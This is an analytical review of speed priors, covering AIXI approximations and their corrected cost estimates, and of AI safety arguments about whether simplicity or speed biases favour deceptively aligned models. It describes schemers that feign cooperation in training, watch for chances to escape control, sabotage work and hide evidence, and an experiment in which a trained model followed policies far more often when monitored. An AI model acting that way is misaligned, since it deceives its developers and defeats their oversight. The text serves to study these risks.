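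Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, replace AIXI's prior with a speed prior and call the result AIXI-Spd. Their speed prior simplifies S_Fast. For a string of n bits, it counts only programs of exactly n bits and stops after phase n². They cannot guarantee that the simplified version is close to the full prior.

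They estimate that computing this prior takes about n⁴ · 2^n steps, but this does not fit their definition. The estimate allows each program i steps in phase i, whereas FAST gives an n-bit program 2^(i−n) steps. In the last phase, phase n², each program therefore runs for up to 2^(n²−n) steps, and the total is about 2^(n²+1). For n = 10, the estimate is about 10 million steps and the corrected total is about 10^30. The mistake would be easy to repair by stopping after phase n + 2 log₂ n. No program would then run for more than n² steps, and the total would be about 2n² · 2^n.

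The error also affects the computing time of the agent, AIXI-Spd. With four possible actions and four possible observations, each coded in two bits, and a lifetime of five steps, the agent needs about 10^13 computation steps to choose an action by Catt and Hutter's formula, but about 10^36 by the corrected count.

Catt and Hutter also propose quantum algorithms. The first uses quantum counting, which needs about 2^(n/2) runs instead of 2^n to estimate how many of the 2^n programs print x. By their count, this reduces the time for the prior to n⁴ · 2^(n/2). By the corrected count, it still saves a factor of 2^(n/2), but for n = 10 that only divides 10^30 by 32.

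Their quantum agent, AIXIq, changes the prior again. It gives the past data to each program as input, instead of conditioning on the data in the usual way, by dividing one probability by another. This avoids estimating extremely small probabilities. Catt and Hutter conjecture that the result is close enough to the real conditional probabilities and that AIXIq is a good approximation of AIXI-Spd, but they prove neither.

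They describe AIXIq as exponentially faster in n, the number of bits per observation or action. However, its running time grows exponentially with the number of different observations times the number of different actions, and n bits can encode 2^n observations. By their formula, AIXIq needs about 10^50 steps to produce its first action in the case of the small agent above, far more than AIXI-Spd needs. AIXIq is faster only if the codes for observations and actions are much longer than necessary.

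Catt and Hutter prove nothing about how much reward either agent would earn. The loss bounds for speed priors do not help here, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### Deciding what to study

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a different decision, in which a self-improving system must choose which data to give more computing time. They calculated that the speed prior predicts almost no further progress in compressing the data. On this view, if a shorter description could be found, a fast program would already have found it. A system that relied on this prediction would give up on everything it had not yet compressed.

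The speed prior assigns a pessimistic probability to another breakthrough, but if one does occur, the expected final description length is almost the same as under M. Under a prior that depends only on the length of the data, such a breakthrough has an expected saving of only about two bits.

Because the time scale of their theory is unrealistically long, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran small programs exhaustively on three simple systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems (which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters), 34 million for the cellular automaton Rule 110, and 2.3 billion for the minimal programming language Brainfuck. They then weighted the outputs by the length prior, M and the speed prior in turn.

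In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, most clearly under M. The speed prior's penalty on slow programs mattered less than it does in the theory. On Rule 110, the speed prior's forecasts were fairly close to those of M because no program there finishes very quickly, so running times differ less. The experiments compare ways of weighting outputs. They do not compare the two speed priors or include an agent that acts on the forecasts. The paper defines its speed prior as S_Fast, but its proof counts program length only once, as S_Kt does.

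## Informal arguments about simplicity, speed and deceptive AI

AI safety researchers took up speed priors because training that favours fast programs might be less likely to produce an AI model that deceives its developers. Many neural networks can do equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards. The network that training produces depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Most of the debate about speed priors and deception has taken place in forum posts, and it relies more on toy programs and rough estimates than on theorems.

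### Why a simplicity prior might favour deception

A trained model is deceptively aligned if it pursues the training goal only to keep a different goal of its own. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) explains this with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. A child inherits a large company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some are schemers who want the company for their own ends. A competent schemer behaves impeccably until he is in charge, so watching the candidates work does not expose him. Likewise, a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an aligned one in training, so which of the two training produces depends only on its inductive bias.

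Hubinger compares their lengths by treating each model as a combination of knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. Models that do well on a hard enough task all need much the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A model whose goal is exactly what its developers want must contain a full description of that goal, which may be long. A model whose goal is to find out what they want and do it needs a reliable description of where to look. A deceptive model can have any goal that reaches beyond training, such as making paperclips, so the simplest one will do. It can work out what its developers want from its knowledge of the world. It therefore saves more length when the intended goal is more complicated.

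*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the related argument that even if perfectly aligned behaviour is the only optimal solution for the training data, an inductive bias can lead to a simpler and more dangerous approximation.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects a schemer's goal to take only slightly fewer parameters to represent than an aligned goal. A model capable of scheming already represents concepts such as "what humans would approve of", so an aligned goal only has to point to one of them. He estimates that representing or pointing to a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model.

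### The case for speed

A deceptive AI's program is short but takes extra computation to run. On each task, the AI has to infer from its own goal that it should do well in training, and then work out what doing well means. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (anonymous, 2022) compares three programs that have the same general knowledge and planning procedure.

| Program | What else it stores | What it computes on each task |
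|---|---|---|
| Honest | A way to read off the intended goal | A plan for the task |
| Fast deceiver | The same, plus its own goal and a test for being outside training | The test, then a plan for the task |
| Simple deceiver | Its own goal and a way to weigh the outside world | Why to play along, what the intended goal is, then a plan for the task |

The fast deceiver might check whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, because its trainers could not fake the answer. The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest program, so neither simplicity nor speed favours it. The simple deceiver is slower than the honest program but may be shorter.

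The author weighs program length against running time using an exchange rate g, which converts length into time. If the simple deceiver is c bits shorter but needs t extra steps, it is preferred when t is less than g(c). (The post prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the argument only makes sense in this direction.) The author's intuition is that t is usually larger than g(c), because a search has to consider wrong candidates before it finds a fact that the honest program stores. Chess programs offer some support for this, because matching a few years of human improvements to their heuristics with computing power alone takes exponentially more of it.

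The author also proposes a training method. The network starts with very few passes of computation per action, and the developers allow slightly more only if it cannot learn the task. Since a deceiver must do everything the honest program does and more, the honest program should succeed first. This works only if each increase is too small to make both programs possible at once. It also fails if the network can carry memories from one task to the next, because a deceiver could then work out the training goal once and recall it in later tasks.

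One commenter objected that real networks, unlike these toy programs, probably do not keep their goals separate from their planning. The author replied that the extra work takes some computing time in any design. But the author conceded another of the commenter's examples, in which an AI that guards diamonds under camera surveillance may learn to fool the cameras without having a secret long-term goal. The speed argument covers neither this behaviour nor an honest program whose goal fits the training tasks but fails elsewhere.

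The effect also depends on whether the bias penalises a program's maximum or average running time. Suppose an easy task takes 100 steps and a hard one takes 1,000. If a deceptive program uses 50 extra steps for deception on the easy task, its maximum is still 1,000, so a penalty on the maximum does not affect it. But its average rises from 550 to 575, so a penalty on the average does. Hubinger thinks training a model to keep its written reasoning short might penalise the average. He expects this to discourage deception on easy inputs, but deception may remain the easiest option on inputs that need a lot of reasoning anyway.

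### The exchange rate in S_Kt and S_Fast

In this debate, "speed prior" can mean almost any preference for less computation. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) applies the term to combinations of a program's length with its maximum or average number of steps, and to combinations of a circuit's size (its number of logic gates) with its depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output). The designer of such a prior chooses how to weigh the two parts, whereas in S_Kt each doubling of running time always counts the same as one extra bit of program length.

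At that rate, penalizing running time does little against a deceiver with a much shorter program. Running ten times longer adds a penalty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the deceiver's program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, it is still 96.7 bits ahead under S_Kt and 196.7 bits ahead under S_Fast, which counts length twice. It would lose its lead only if it ran at least 2^100 (about 10^30) times longer than the honest program under S_Kt, or 2^200 (about 10^60) times longer under S_Fast. If its program were only 3 bits shorter, a deceiver that ran ten times longer would narrowly lose under S_Kt but still win under S_Fast.

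Under these priors, a deceiver also doesn't have to start afresh on each task. The priors are based on the time taken by one continuous run that prints the whole sequence, and the machine's work tapes keep their contents throughout. If a deceiver spent a million steps of a trillion-step run working out the training goal, the added time penalty would be about a millionth of a bit.

A fixed penalty per step would be much harsher. At one bit per 1,000 steps, a deceiver that is 100 bits shorter loses its advantage once it needs more than 100,000 extra steps. But the same penalty would ruin prediction. Suppose a short program prints n symbols in n² steps, while another program contains those symbols verbatim and copies them out in n steps. S_Kt favors the short program on long sequences, because the copying program grows by a bit for every symbol. With the fixed penalty, the short program's total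 is about n²/1,000 bits and the copying program's is about n, so the copying program is favored after roughly 1,000 symbols, even though it contains no information about what comes next.

### Lookup tables and generalisation

This is a version of an objection that Hubinger raises against speed priors in general. If the penalty on time is strong enough, the best program is a lookup table that memorises the training data. Giving simplicity more weight avoids this, but the prior may then again favour the deceiver, whose program is shorter. Penalising circuit size might solve the problem, because a large table needs many gates. The number of gates is also a kind of description length, so the relative weight of simplicity and speed doesn't have to be tuned. Hubinger knows of no particular reason why the resulting balance would or would not rule out deception.

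Less extreme shortcuts can also fail on new data. In another of Hubinger's examples, a program learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls collide only with their near neighbours during training, a fast program saves time by checking only those pairs, but its predictions fail once the balls mix. A simplicity prior favours one general rule for all pairs. The counterargument is that training data in which the balls mix would force the fast program to learn the general rule.

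Hubinger also cites double descent, in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. In his machine translation example, the smallest network that fits the training data performs worst of those on the graph. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior and that developers will move away from favoring speed to stay competitive.

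But that experiment varied the width of the network, and a wider network of the same depth has about as many sequential steps. Hubinger accepts this reply in part. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth might barely reduce performance. His conclusion about real-world data also needs more support than double descent provides. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), explanations of why large networks generalise typically assume a hidden bias towards simple solutions, and must also assume that this bias is a good one.

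In theory, this objection does not apply to S_Kt, since its loss bounds cover every source whose probabilities are quick to estimate. Physics may be an exception, because, as Hubinger points out, quantum mechanics has compact equations but takes enormous computation to simulate, which favours simplicity. Schmidhuber reasoned the other way, using his prior to predict that large quantum computers would not work well. Hubinger thinks a speed prior might do better for brains and other things that evolved to save energy.

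### Fast programs that search for simple ones

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, conjectured that the fastest way to solve a task never involves deception. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues against this. A minimal circuit is the smallest one that performs a task well enough.

The smallest circuit that handles a large collection of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples" might contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a solution to the task at hand and then runs it. A fast search takes a solution that is easy to find, which is probably a simple one and not necessarily the fastest, so the worry about simplicity applies here too.

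Suppose the search finds a deceptive program on just one of these tasks. Hubinger then combines the collection into a single task, which begins by presenting one of the original tasks at random. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on the collection, so the minimal circuit is the same as before and is therefore deceptive on at least one input.

A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception or of search. It would work for any behaviour that a minimal circuit shows on one task in a collection. So the proof only establishes that an open question about collections of tasks has the same answer as an open question about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, but said that its assumptions are plausible because of the story about search.

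A critic challenged that story too, arguing that if a search always ends with the same solution, a faster circuit could contain the solution and skip the search. Hubinger replied that this works only for a limited number of tasks, because each additional task makes a table of solutions larger, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. He doubts, for instance, that anything beats a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. The critic still expected a set of good heuristics to be faster than learning from scratch. No one has shown which of them is right for the tasks on which companies train AI models.

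Hubinger notes that a preference for simplicity has a similar weakness. The simplest search algorithm may use a different measure of simplicity from the prior that selected it.

### Do trained networks follow either prior?

An ordinary network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, whether it needs them or not. This limits running time, but a deceptive network that fits within the limit incurs no penalty for its running time.

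It is also unclear what it means for training to favour simplicity. Carlsmith finds the debate vague about both what simplicity is and how training is supposed to select for it. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. In that sense every learning method favours simplicity, but what counts as simple depends on the method. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggested that the most important factor is how likely a network with random weights is to compute a given function before training. Hubinger cites experiments in which this likelihood roughly matched the chance that gradient descent would find the function.

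Both priors might not matter if the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things. Hubinger describes a network that first acquires a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins in a game, and later comes to understand its own training. A small change could then make it care about coins in the long run, so that it would start doing what training rewards and its performance would jump. Gradient descent, which takes whatever small changes help most, might favour this route even if the final program were neither the shortest nor the fastest. As evidence that the route matters, he mentions copies of the same language model that generalised very differently after further training on the same data. But other networks settle on the same exact solution to an arithmetic problem after long training, whatever they did earlier. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the route matters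 little, and he expected deception either way.

### What the extra reasoning costs

Carlsmith tries to quantify the extra computation that scheming requires. A schemer has to decide to pretend to cooperate and keep checking whether it could now escape human control. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence. He thinks the decision may take little computation, but the checking could take a lot when developers set traps.

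His calculation covers only the decision. If a network performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input and the decision takes at least 10, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. By his estimate above, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. This makes sense if a given percentage of the computation matters about as much as the same percentage of the parameters. S_Kt favors the simpler goal instead, because a 0.1% increase in running time counts the same as about 0.0014 extra bits of program length, which saving a single bit would more than offset.

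Carlsmith adds that both effects could be too small to matter compared with choices such as when to stop training. He also partly answers the objection that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and avoid working it out again. The stored conclusion takes up space, and once it produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep it and discard the hidden goal that led to it.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have room for many more steps. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its developers put no pressure on it to keep its reasoning harmless, yet its chains of thought in ordinary training contain no signs of scheming. The author doubts that speed explains this. The author proposes an experiment in which the model starts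 out with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning, and gives a 75% chance that a similar amount of training with a mild penalty on length would not remove the scheming.

The post argues that schemers who try hard at mathematics problems are very unlikely, mainly because such models first learn from human text. Speed matters indirectly. A short answer leaves little room for scheming, and because the same weights produce short and long reasoning, a model that is benign in one is likely to be benign in the other. The author lowered the estimated probability of scheming in the first AIs that could make alignment research ten times faster from about 25% to about 15%.

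Training can also strengthen the extra reasoning. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible and a habit of treating rules as means to an end. They then rewarded it for good work and for following company policies that made it less helpful, such as pushing customers towards a more expensive plan. They monitored every rewarded episode. Before training, the model followed the policies 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points, and the model's chains of thought contained explicit reasoning about oversight. A control model without the implanted traits mostly did not develop such a gap. The experiment did not test a speed penalty, but it shows that a model can keep and expand this kind of reasoning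 when the reward does not penalize computation.

Penalties on the length of written reasoning are the closest practical equivalent of a speed prior. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, two small models trained on mathematics with such a penalty became more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had used a hint, though they also took some shortcuts. The experiment did not measure scheming. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a more relevant trial, in which models that researchers had deliberately given misaligned motives went through 15 training steps with a length penalty. Such a trial can test whether a penalty removes existing deceptive reasoning. But the speed argument is that a penalty present from the start makes deception less likely to develop, and neither experiment tests that. A length penalty also doesn't apply to computation inside the network, so a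 model could avoid it by scheming without writing anything down.
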